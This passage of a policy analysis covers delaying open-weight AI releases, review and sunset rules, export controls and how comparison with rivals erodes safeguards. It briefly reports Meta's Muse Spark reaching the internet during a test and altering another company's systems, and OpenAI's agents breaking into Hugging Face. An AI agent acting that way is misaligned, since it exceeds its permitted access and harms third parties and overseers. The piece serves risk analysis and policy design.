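Better forecasts lengthen it too. Toner starts the clock when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. If F is the time between that forecast and the first capable model, then

buffer = F + min(D, L)

If defenders get six months' notice and a rival takes five months to catch up, defenders have up to eleven months. Earlier notice would give them more time, but delaying the release past the fifth month would not, because the rival will have caught up by then.

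*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the general aim as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper calls for this adaptation alongside efforts to influence which AI systems people build and how those systems spread. Controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Against hacking, Toner suggests helping the operators of power grids, water plants and similar services rework their security. She would also encourage companies to build new capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers can download them, and have governments plan for recovery after a major attack. She offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

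Anthropic tried something similar with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Thinking Machines compares this to the way security researchers report a flaw to the software's maker before announcing it. The maker then has some time to prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw.

The Heron example shows how a delay could help. Suppose Heron finds serious flaws in water-plant software in January, and the developer reports them to the software's makers, who issue patches a month later. Each month after that, 20% of the plants that are still exposed install the patches.

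| Date | Months since January | Plants still exposed | Models attackers can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 | 64% | Heron, if the delay is 3 months |
| November | 10 | 13% | Plover |
| The following January | 12 | 9% | Plover, and Heron if the delay is 12 months |

If the developer waits until November, most plants are safe from these flaws by the time attackers have a suitable model. The last two months of the delay help less, because attackers can use Plover against the plants that are still vulnerable. If nobody had reported the flaws in January, every plant would still be vulnerable in November, and the delay would only have postponed the attacks.

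Real patching can be faster or slower. The Manhattan Institute's newsletter *New Policy Memo* reports that in October 2026 intelligence and security agencies warned of serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. PHP's developers released a patch quickly. But the newsletter quotes research finding that the firms most at risk of attack spend too little on defence. Those firms may be the last to install a patch, and a general average may not reflect their delays.

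A patch also fixes only the flaws that somebody has found, so defenders have to keep searching, preferably with better models than the attackers have. If the hacking ability of closed models doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows about 2.8-fold in seven months (2^(7/4.7)). A defender with the newest closed model would have a considerable advantage over an attacker whose model is seven months behind. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but a stronger model doesn't help a water plant that has no staff to install the patches.

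### Why biology may need more time than software

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the same patch to every user. Protecting people from a disease is harder, because even in an emergency a vaccine has to be designed, trialled, manufactured and then given to millions of people. Britain authorised its first covid vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Open-weight models' lag on hacking tests is shorter than those eleven months.

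Some biological defences need less time. Toner suggests that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and that governments stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. A government with money and legal authority could begin all of these within months, but a later government can reverse them. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that Toner's example of DNA screening comes from.

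Another disadvantage of vaccines compared with patches is that an attacker can often choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't cover. Toner therefore favours medicines that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have been working on for decades.

Suppose the necessary biological defences take three years, and a comparable open model arrives after seven months. Even if a developer withholds its own weights for the full three years, people can download the rival model for 29 months before the defences are ready. The developer cannot close that gap by waiting longer. It would have to persuade or compel other developers either to wait as well or to make models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

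Thinking Machines is investigating the latter. It suspects that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer could remove before training. It cites early research in which such filtering lowered models' scores on hazardous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. A model without this knowledge might need no delay. But a capable model might work out what the missing documents contained, and dangerous science may be too hard to separate from ordinary science to remove cleanly. Hacking ability is probably harder to filter out because much of it draws on ordinary programming skill.

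In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for known biological threats, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating them. She considered that report a clear enough forecast. More than a year of the buffer has now passed.

### Does a dangerous model become safer with age?

A model's abilities don't change while its weights sit on a developer's server, so an objector can reasonably ask why a fixed delay should make publishing them acceptable. Zvi goes further in a section of *AI #179 Part 2* titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

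The objection is right about the model, but the risk also depends on what people can attack with it. Thinking Machines similarly says that a model held back today may become less risky as the world around it changes. In the example above, the flaws Heron found threatened 64% of plants in April and 13% in November. Heron would have been just as dangerous in November if the plants had done nothing.

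A delay without new defences still avoids the harm that would have happened in the meantime. If publishing Heron would add four attacks a year, waiting ten months avoids about three. After publication, though, attacks would occur at the same yearly rate as without the delay. A few months' delay has some value against a threat that could kill millions of people, but it doesn't make publication safe.

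The objection is therefore strongest where good defences don't exist or take much longer to build than the lag lasts. It applies more to biology than to hacking, and a fixed delay is a poor rule for a model with serious biological skills. It applies little to models without dangerous capabilities, which Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls a public good.

A developer that wants its delay to reduce risk could publish a list of defensive work at the start: which flaws to report, which groups to give early access, and how many exposed systems should have patches by a given date. It could then check progress against the list before releasing the weights. If the work is late and no comparable open model exists, the developer has a reason to wait longer. If a comparable open model exists, waiting longer reduces risk much less, and the unpatched systems need help whether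 or not the developer releases its weights.

Toner warns that even a well-used buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive at once, or a new technique could make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Delaying releases would not help in the second case, because attackers would already have the models. Toner also limits her argument to misuse, and is less confident that people could adapt to AI systems that escape their control.

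Delay also hurts defenders. In a letter supporting open weights, Microsoft and other companies argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Early access helps the defenders a developer selects, but thousands of small organisations will never be selected. Some closed models also refuse legitimate security work. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral says that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in a hacking benchmark on which leading closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. A small water company that must wait a year for Heron may therefore have no good way to test its own systems until Plover arrives.

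## How would regular reviews and sunset rules work?

A review is a check, on a set date or after a stated event, of whether a restriction still reduces risk. A sunset rule sets what happens if nobody decides in time. US export law has contained versions of both since the 1990s. A company can argue that foreign buyers already have something as good as the product it is barred from selling them, and the government must reply by a deadline. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that extended the idea to AI weights, but it dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Its 2026 programme for checking models before release apparently excludes open-weight models.

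### A review step by step

None of the tiering proposals described earlier includes a full procedure for reviewing a tier. A regulator could build one from the export rules and from tests that evaluators already run.

The simplest trigger for a review is a date. If reviews happen once a year and a comparable open-weight model is equally likely to appear on any day, it will have been out for six months on average before reviewers consider it, and for almost a year at worst. Reviews every six months would halve both delays.

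A new open-weight model can start a review before the scheduled date. Anyone could report a comparable model, and the reviewers would open a case if the report included credible evidence. Incidents can also start an early review. If criminals carry out an attack with an open-weight model that had seemed too weak for it, the earlier tests were probably wrong. If an approved holder misuses the restricted model, the reviewers may need to tighten the restriction. Fixed dates are still necessary because some changes happen without a new model or an incident. For example, programmers may slowly improve the tools around an old open-weight model until it can do what the restricted one does.

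Next, the reviewers choose which models to compare. They need the restricted model and, for each hazard that led to the restriction, the best open-weight models, including modified versions that users have published. They should settle the list before testing so that nobody can pick models afterwards to support a preferred conclusion.

The worst-case tests should cover the same hazards, and at least one should be private. The reviewers also decide beforehand how large a difference between the models they will accept.

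Testing and deciding are separate jobs. A government institute could run the tests, and a named official could make the decision by a deadline. The developer would supply the weights and comment on the results but would have no vote.

Finally, the reviewers would publish the models they compared, the date each rival first became available to download, the scores with their margins of error, the decision and its reasons, and the date of the next review. They would keep the test tasks and any working attacks private.

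### Heron comes up for review

In the invented example, Heron's developer gave the weights to thirty vetted security teams in January, and another lab published Plover in November. On 1 December the small water company reported Plover to the reviewers, who accepted the evidence and gave themselves four months.

Two skills led to Heron's restriction: building exploits for water-plant software and taking over a whole plant. The reviewers will count Plover as comparable if they can rule out that Heron leads by more than ten percentage points on either skill. To save money, they strengthen Heron's hazardous skills but only remove Plover's safeguards.

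| Test | Attempts per model | Heron | Plover | Heron's lead in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | 400 | 60% | 59% | 1 (−6 to 8) |
| Taking over a simulated plant | 20 | 45% | 30% | 15 (−15 to 45) |

The exploit test is conclusive because a lead of more than ten points is outside the range. The other test is inconclusive because Plover could be anywhere from 15 points better than Heron to 45 points worse, and some of Heron's apparent lead may come from the extra training that only Heron received.

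About 180 attempts per model would narrow the range to ten points either way, if each attempt is independent. At $85 per attempt, which is what a full run with an Opus model cost in AISI's network test, testing both models would cost about $31,000. That is little money for a decision that nobody can reverse. But extra attempts can't show whether the simulation resembles a real plant, where staff might notice an intruder.

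On 1 April the official therefore keeps Heron off public download. She gives access to water companies that can't run Plover, orders the extra attempts, and sets a new date of 1 July. In June the results show Heron four points ahead, with a range of −6 to 14. This estimate is much better, but it still doesn't rule out a lead of more than ten points.

The official could order another round, but Plover's successor may be released before it ends. Eventually she has to decide without a clear answer or let the date pass. If the rules don't specify what happens then, Heron stays restricted only because it already was.

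### What a sunset rule adds

A sunset rule sets a date and an outcome in advance, and anyone who wants a different outcome has to make the case before that date. The table compares automatic renewal with two kinds of expiry. Automatic renewal is the opposite of a sunset rule and is in effect periodic review.

| What happens if nobody acts | Who has to make the case | Likely mistake | Can anyone correct it? |
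|---|---|---|---|
| The weights go to public download | Whoever wants to keep the restriction | Publishing a model that still adds risk | No |
| The model moves to a lower restricted tier | Whoever wants to keep the present tier | Admitting people too early | Partly, since the developer can stop admitting people but they keep their copies |
| The restriction renews itself | Whoever wants wider access | Keeping a restriction that no longer helps | Yes, at any later review |

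The right default depends on how bad each mistake is and how long it lasts. Suppose that publishing Heron too early would do 100 units of harm, while a pointless restriction costs honest users 2 units a month. If somebody will look again in six months, a pointless renewal costs 12 units. Let p be the chance that the restriction still helps. Publishing by default has the lower expected cost only if

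p × 100 < (1 − p) × 12

so p has to be below about 11%. If nobody looks again for ten years, a pointless renewal costs 240 units, and publishing is the better default whenever p is below about 71%. Automatic renewal is therefore a cautious choice only if somebody really does look again.

For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the harm might be 100,000 units instead of 100. Publishing by default would then be better only if p were below about 0.24%, even with a ten-year wait. A rule that makes the weights public when restrictions expire is hard to defend for such a model, though it makes more sense for one that might produce spam.

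As a compromise, an expired restriction could move the model to a lower tier that is still restricted. If the official misses her July date, any water company that passes an identity check could then get Heron, but the public still could not. This works less well for a model that outsiders can use only through a service, because the next tier down would mean handing over the weights for the first time. That is a large step to take over a missed deadline. For such a model, the rule could widen access to the service instead.

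Each default also gives some developers a reason to stall. Sending evidence late helps a developer that wants to publish its weights if the restriction expires by default, and one that earns money from exclusive access if it renews by default. Reviewers could avoid this by holding a copy of the weights from the start, so that they can test without the developer's help, but that adds another copy that could be stolen.

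### Foreign-availability reviews in US export control

American companies need a licence to export certain sensitive goods, software and technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these export controls, and its *Part 768* explains how companies can have one lifted when foreigners can already get a comparable product elsewhere. The procedure applies only to controls imposed for national security.

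It works as follows:

1. A company can submit a claim at any time. An official technical committee can also start a review, and so can the Secretary of Commerce.
2. If the Bureau finds enough evidence to believe the claim may be right, it announces the review publicly and asks the defence and state departments and the intelligence agencies for information.
3. The Bureau checks four criteria. The rival product must be of comparable quality, come from a source outside the United States, be available in fact to the country concerned, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective.
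4. On a company's claim, the Secretary decides within four months of the start and publishes the result within five. A committee's claim gets an answer in 90 days, while a review that the Secretary starts has no deadline.
5. If the product meets the criteria, the control goes, unless there is a foreign-policy reason to keep it or the President overrides the finding because losing the control would harm national security.

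Under its sunset rule, the override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the rival product. The President can extend it by up to twelve months, but only by certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing and determining that the control is still needed. If the rival product is still available when the talks end, the Bureau removes the licence requirement. When an override concerns a company's claim, the government must also publish its reasons and an estimate of the override's cost to the economy.

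The company thus has the initial burden of proof and must produce evidence that a rival exists. Once the Secretary agrees, the burden shifts to the government, which has to justify every further month of restriction. A rule for model weights could copy this directly. The water company would have to show that Plover is probably comparable to Heron, and whoever wanted to keep Heron restricted would then have a fixed number of months to explain why.

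Other parts fit less well. The quantity criterion is easily met because anyone can copy a file, though a rival model that needs 64 processors is hardly available in fact to a lone attacker. The foreign-source criterion would have to be dropped, because an attacker can download OpenAI's gpt-oss as easily as a Chinese model. But the test of comparable quality transfers well. It covers function, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control, which for Heron would mean hacking skill rather than general ability.

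Negotiation is much less useful for weights than for machine tools, because a foreign government can stop a factory from exporting tools but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. An override for Heron would give defenders time to patch their systems and might discourage the next release, but Plover would still be available when the override ended.

The process could also be too slow. Four months for the decision and eighteen for the longest override add up to 22 months, at least three times the lag of four to seven months on hacking tests. By then, open-weight developers would have long since passed the model in dispute.

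The Bureau can reopen a finding in either direction if conditions change. If it restores a control on a machine tool, the control applies to the next shipment. Restoring a control on model weights helps only if the developer hasn't already published them.

The regulations also include a narrower remedy. If the Bureau refuses a company's licence application, or says it intends to, the company has 90 days to argue that the foreign buyer could get a comparable product anyway. If the company succeeds, the approval covers only the items, countries and quantities in that application. The Bureau still refuses if approval would itself make the control ineffective. Heron's reviewers could also admit one applicant without reopening the whole restriction, as long as they kept count of how many they had admitted.

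A written right to a review doesn't ensure that anyone maintains the procedure. In May 2026 the text still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries" and described consultations with the "former COCOM regime", a Cold War body. It also cited the Export Administration Act, although the Bureau's main powers now come from a 2018 law. A review procedure for AI models could become outdated much faster.

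### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was the first US rule to control exports of model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. The government would refuse licences for most of the world by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could use an exception if they stored the weights securely.

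The Bureau of Industry and Security also said the rule would not require a licence for a closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Anyone with bad intentions could download the better model and would have no reason to steal the weaker one. This exemption applied the foreign-availability argument to AI, and it took effect automatically, without anyone filing a claim.

The rule defined "less powerful" by the number of operations used in training. Officials would take the most advanced open-weight model, judged on a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate needed no licence. An exporter could classify its own model by following official guidance, or technical opinions from the US AI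 Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask the Bureau.

Suppose the threshold was 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would. If a better open-weight model then raised the threshold to 5 × 10²⁶, the second model would no longer need a licence. When the rule came out, the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption probably covered no models at first.

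The method had a flaw that could have exempted a more dangerous model. The Bureau noted that closed developers have secret techniques that get more ability out of the same computing power. A developer with such techniques could have trained a model that was better than any open-weight model but used fewer operations than the limit, so the exemption would have covered it. The rule also relied on general benchmarks, which can miss hazardous skills.

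The limit could only rise. As published methods improve, matching the best open-weight model should take fewer operations. But the rule specified that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so that exporters could be sure an exempt model would stay exempt. This meant the government gave up a way to correct an exemption that had become too generous.

Ending the licence requirement would have let the developer choose again where to send its weights, without making any of them public. This is a milder kind of expiry than any in the table above. Most government restrictions would probably end this way, because lifting a ban on publication doesn't require anyone to publish.

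The rule didn't control published weights. The Bureau judged that "for now" the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks, since small companies and independent researchers depend on them. So a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could lawfully publish them online for everyone. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exemptions like this made the control on weights "largely symbolic". That slightly overstates the case, because leading closed developers had strong commercial reasons not to publish, and the licence requirement would have mattered for them.

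The comparison was never tested in practice because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department cited burdens on American companies and damage to relations with other countries, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether automatically exempting overtaken models is a good idea.

### From monitoring open weights to testing them

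The Bureau was following advice from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, when it left open weights unrestricted. NTIA published a report on open-weight models in July 2024. Its chapter *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* compares three policies: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

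NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models before imposing any restrictions. Restrictions might keep some dangerous models from people who would misuse them, but they would also hold back safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Monitoring would let the government restrict particular models later if the evidence justified it. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would be expensive and would require companies to hand over information. It would also leave the risks of open weights in place in the meantime.

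Audits of closed models could inform these reviews. NTIA observed that closed models are good indicators of what open-weight models will be able to do later, so it recommended that the government standardise testing and encourage, or where appropriate require, audits of some closed models, especially those more capable than the best open-weight ones. Officials could use an audit of Heron in January to anticipate what Plover might do in November.

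CAISI already compares open-weight models with closed ones. Its comparisons would be useful in a review, but they don't oblige anyone to reconsider a closed model's restrictions.

Developers' own tests would be a poor substitute. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 paper by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examined how developers and others had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Evaluators designed existing methods for closed models, so these methods largely miss the risks specific to open-weight ones. The paper proposes four standards for "proportional evaluation", labelled PE1 to PE4, to address those risks.

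Only one of the 37 families met all four standards, and most met none. The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, but a reviewer who wanted to compare Heron with one of them would usually find that nobody had run suitable tests, and would have to run them. That could take weeks for each rival. The families that Paskov and colleagues examined came out at more than two a month, so reviewers would need a quick first check to decide which new families deserve a full comparison.

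The evidence has improved for the most capable models released since then, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which reviewers most need to compare. But most public tests concern hacking, so a review of a model restricted for its biological skills would still have very little evidence to use.

### The US pre-release review of 2026

A government review before release would be an obvious way to gather the missing evidence. The US set one up in the summer of 2026, but apparently only for closed models.

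*White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* (Park) reports that officials briefed industry leaders on the final version of the voluntary framework on 4 August. Under the framework, closed developers face a 30-day federal review, while developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3 face none. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) adds that the exemption apparently covers American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, though the administration has disclosed little about the programme.

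MacCarthy traces the exemption partly to a campaign by the chip company Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. Officials had suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in response to alleged distillation from American ones, and the campaign defended open weights in general. MacCarthy agrees that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but thinks this doesn't justify exempting them from testing.

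MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems because the testing company had misconfigured the environment. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why making the weights public should exempt the new version from equally strict testing, and his point is stronger because publication can't be reversed. The Diffusion Rule had the same gap. Both policies put the heavier burden on developers that keep control of their weights, which slightly rewards developers for giving up that control.

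A decision about Heron depends on worst-case testing. This avoids the common objection that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is futile because users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, through distillation or retraining. That reply is rather weak, since a closed developer can cut off customers who try to retrain its model.

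The exemption matters less for Heron's review than it may seem, because Plover affects the decision only after its weights are public, when anybody can test it. But officials do lose advance notice. If they could examine Plover a month before release, they could have results ready on the day it came out and could warn water companies. Without early access, they can't start testing until attackers can download the model too.

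Officials can't compel a Chinese developer to wait for them, but they can sometimes test its model early, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. MacCarthy would go further and let any model, foreign or domestic, into the American market only if it complied with US safety rules, and he would ban models that fail. Copies would still circulate, but he argues that the law can reach the websites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them. If he is right, a ban on Plover would make it harder to find and run, so fewer casual attackers would have a substitute for Heron. That would be a reason to keep Heron restricted for longer.

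The US government can restrict a closed model abruptly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Officials who impose a restriction this quickly have had little time to gather evidence for it, and a short expiry date would give them a reason to gather it afterwards.

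## Can comparison with rivals wear restrictions away altogether?

Comparison with rivals can wear restrictions away altogether if reviewers accept a small increase in risk each time and then add the newly published model to the baseline. A series of such releases can raise the risk to a level that nobody would have accepted in a single step. In 2025 at least six large AI companies had safety policies that compared their models with rivals' in some way. So far there is little evidence that any of them has used such a comparison to lower its safeguards, though Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because it couldn't count on its rivals to take the same precautions.

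### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator lets a developer publish a model's weights if the release raises the risk of misuse by no more than 10%. The baseline is the risk from the open-weight models that people can download that day. If the first release uses its full allowance, the risk rises from 1 to 1.1. The next developer's baseline includes that model, so the second release can add 10% of 1.1. After n such releases,

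risk = 1.1ⁿ

| Release | Increase over the latest baseline | Risk compared with the start | Within a cap of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 1.10 | Yes |
| 4th | 10% | 1.46 | Yes |
| 5th | 10% | 1.61 | No |
| 8th | 10% | 2.14 | No |

Reviewers of the eighth release see the same modest 10% increase as reviewers of the first, but the risk is now 2.14 times its original level. A cap of 1.5 times the original risk would have ended the series after four releases.

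Each release also adds more risk than the one before, because it adds 10% of a larger total. The first release adds 0.10 and the eighth adds 0.19. If the regulator instead let each release add a tenth of the original risk, the total would grow more slowly, reaching 1.8 after eight releases, but it would still have no upper limit.

The baseline moves only when a release surpasses the best existing open-weight model, which most releases don't do. In hacking, three releases did so in the summer of 2026: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. At that pace, eight such releases would take about eight months. Nobody has measured how much each of the three raised the risk of real attacks, so the 10% is only an illustration.

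Heron's reviewers could cause the same drift without meaning to. They agreed to count Plover as comparable if Heron led by no more than ten percentage points. Suppose Heron's true lead is eight points and they release its weights. They then compare the next restricted model with Heron, and that model is also eight points ahead. After three such decisions, people can download a model 24 points better than Plover, although the reviewers never accepted a lead of more than ten points in any one decision.

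Mistakes add up in the same direction, because a model that reviewers wrongly publish raises the baseline for every later decision.

### Measuring from before AI or from today

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two baselines for marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

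In the example of the 100 would-be attackers, nobody succeeds without a model, Plover alone leads to four successful attacks, and publishing an equally good Heron brings the number to five. Heron's release therefore adds one attack compared with a post-AI baseline, while the two models together add five compared with a pre-AI baseline. If later releases each add one more, each will look as harmless as Heron against the post-AI baseline, and only the pre-AI baseline will show the total rising.

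Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines can produce exactly this situation, in which each model seems safe and the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers:

- say which baseline they are using;
- be more open about what drives the risk;
- prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

The last of these is the hardest for open-weight models, because any reduction has to come from better defences. In the series of eight releases, defenders would have to prevent about 30% of the expected harm to bring the risk from 2.14 back to 1.5.

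An official deciding whether to publish Heron needs the post-AI figure to see what her decision would change, and the pre-AI figure to see how bad things have become overall. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is stricter about the post-AI comparison. It describes marginal risk as a possible slippery slope and rejects comparing a new frontier model with every other available model, since some widely copied models already lack sufficient safeguards. It favors comparisons with standard tools such as web search. For Heron, that would mean ignoring Plover and keeping the restriction because of attacks that people can already carry out.

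Developers could also count models they only expect rivals to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. A rule for re-tiering can avoid this by counting only weights people can already download.

### The companies' clauses

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to any they find. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The table shows the situation at that time.

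| Company | What it compared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rivals that had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI | A rival's high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It could lower its safeguards for that kind of risk |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar abilities and weaker security | It might protect its own weights less strictly |
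| Meta | Whether a catastrophe would happen without its model | A model counted as critical only if the answer was no |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models | It considered the capability its model added |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as web search | It looked for help beyond what those offered |

Amazon didn't mention rival models by name, so its place on the list depends on how Williams and colleagues read "existing tools". They also found it unclear how Meta applied its test in practice. Google DeepMind's clause is the most relevant to release tiers because it concerns the protection of weights. The table uses the version that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced. Google DeepMind updated that announcement in April 2026, so the wording may have changed.

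Under Meta's test, if two models are equally dangerous, neither is critical, because each developer can argue that the catastrophe could happen with the other's model. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable.

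OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and critics objected at the time, according to Fortune (2025). Before using the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a system, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

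The clause is apparently still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework, which contains it, the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no replacement seems to have come out by December.

### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

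Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the condition was easier to meet: a rival had to pose a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that lowering its own safeguards would then add little risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government for regulation.

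Alongside that clause, Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required a pause if adequate protections weren't ready in time.

Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026. If a competitor had already released a comparable or better model, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to do alone. Anthropic's reason is that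 if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

The new policy also makes a comparison with rivals harder to hide. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and for each threat it must describe the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

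- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These procedures require Anthropic to be more open than the 2025 clause did, but they don't limit how high the total risk may go.

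### What the EU Code allows

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code distinguishes safety measures, such as filters on a model's answers, from security measures, which protect the weights against theft. Williams and colleagues conclude that Commitment 6, on security, appears to permit comparison with open models. It exempts developers from the security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public.

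The reasoning is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule. An open-weight model that only equals the restricted model isn't enough to relax the restrictions. This leaves some room for error, but a developer that judged capability by a general index could still get the comparison wrong.

Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether a developer may relax its safety measures on the same grounds. The difference matters because filters also guard against accidents.

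### One defector or many small steps

Williams and colleagues argue that comparison could erode standards even if every company measured risk perfectly. This could happen suddenly, if the least responsible developer weakens its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business. It could also happen gradually, if many companies each make a small change that looks reasonable by itself and nobody tracks the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the same concern about gradual erosion, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep."

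Open weights make the sudden route easier. If a closed rival loosens its filters, it can tighten them again, and other companies can then no longer cite it to justify looser filters of their own. A developer that publishes weights changes the baseline permanently, even if it later regrets the decision, and its government may not object to the release.

The release of gpt-oss in 2025 shows how the gradual route could begin. OpenAI justified publishing the weights by comparing them with existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this kind of comparison a "moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and note that the company set it internally, without outside oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI had accepted that gpt-oss might add a little biological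 capability. When Thinking Machines compared Inkling with existing open-weight models a year later, gpt-oss was one of the models people could already download. Both steps appear to have been small, and nobody has shown that either caused harm.

Other developments in 2026 suggest that restrictions can survive comparison with rivals. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, even though GLM-5.3 was narrowing the gap in hacking by late August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes how the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its own accident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than its rivals' releases did. Anthropic said in July that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not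 yet arisen.

The evidence that promises have weakened is therefore clearer than the evidence that practice has. This is only moderately reassuring, because a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep.

### The case for comparing with rivals

A defender of comparison can accept the arithmetic and still reject an absolute limit. Suppose eight releases have brought the risk to 2.14, and a developer holds a model that is exactly as dangerous as the best one people can download, and the same people could use either. Publishing it would add nothing to the risk of misuse, and withholding it wouldn't bring the risk back to 1.5, because the other weights are already out. The restriction would therefore have no benefit, but it would still keep the model from honest users who have no good substitute, and the developer would still have to pay for vetting and security.

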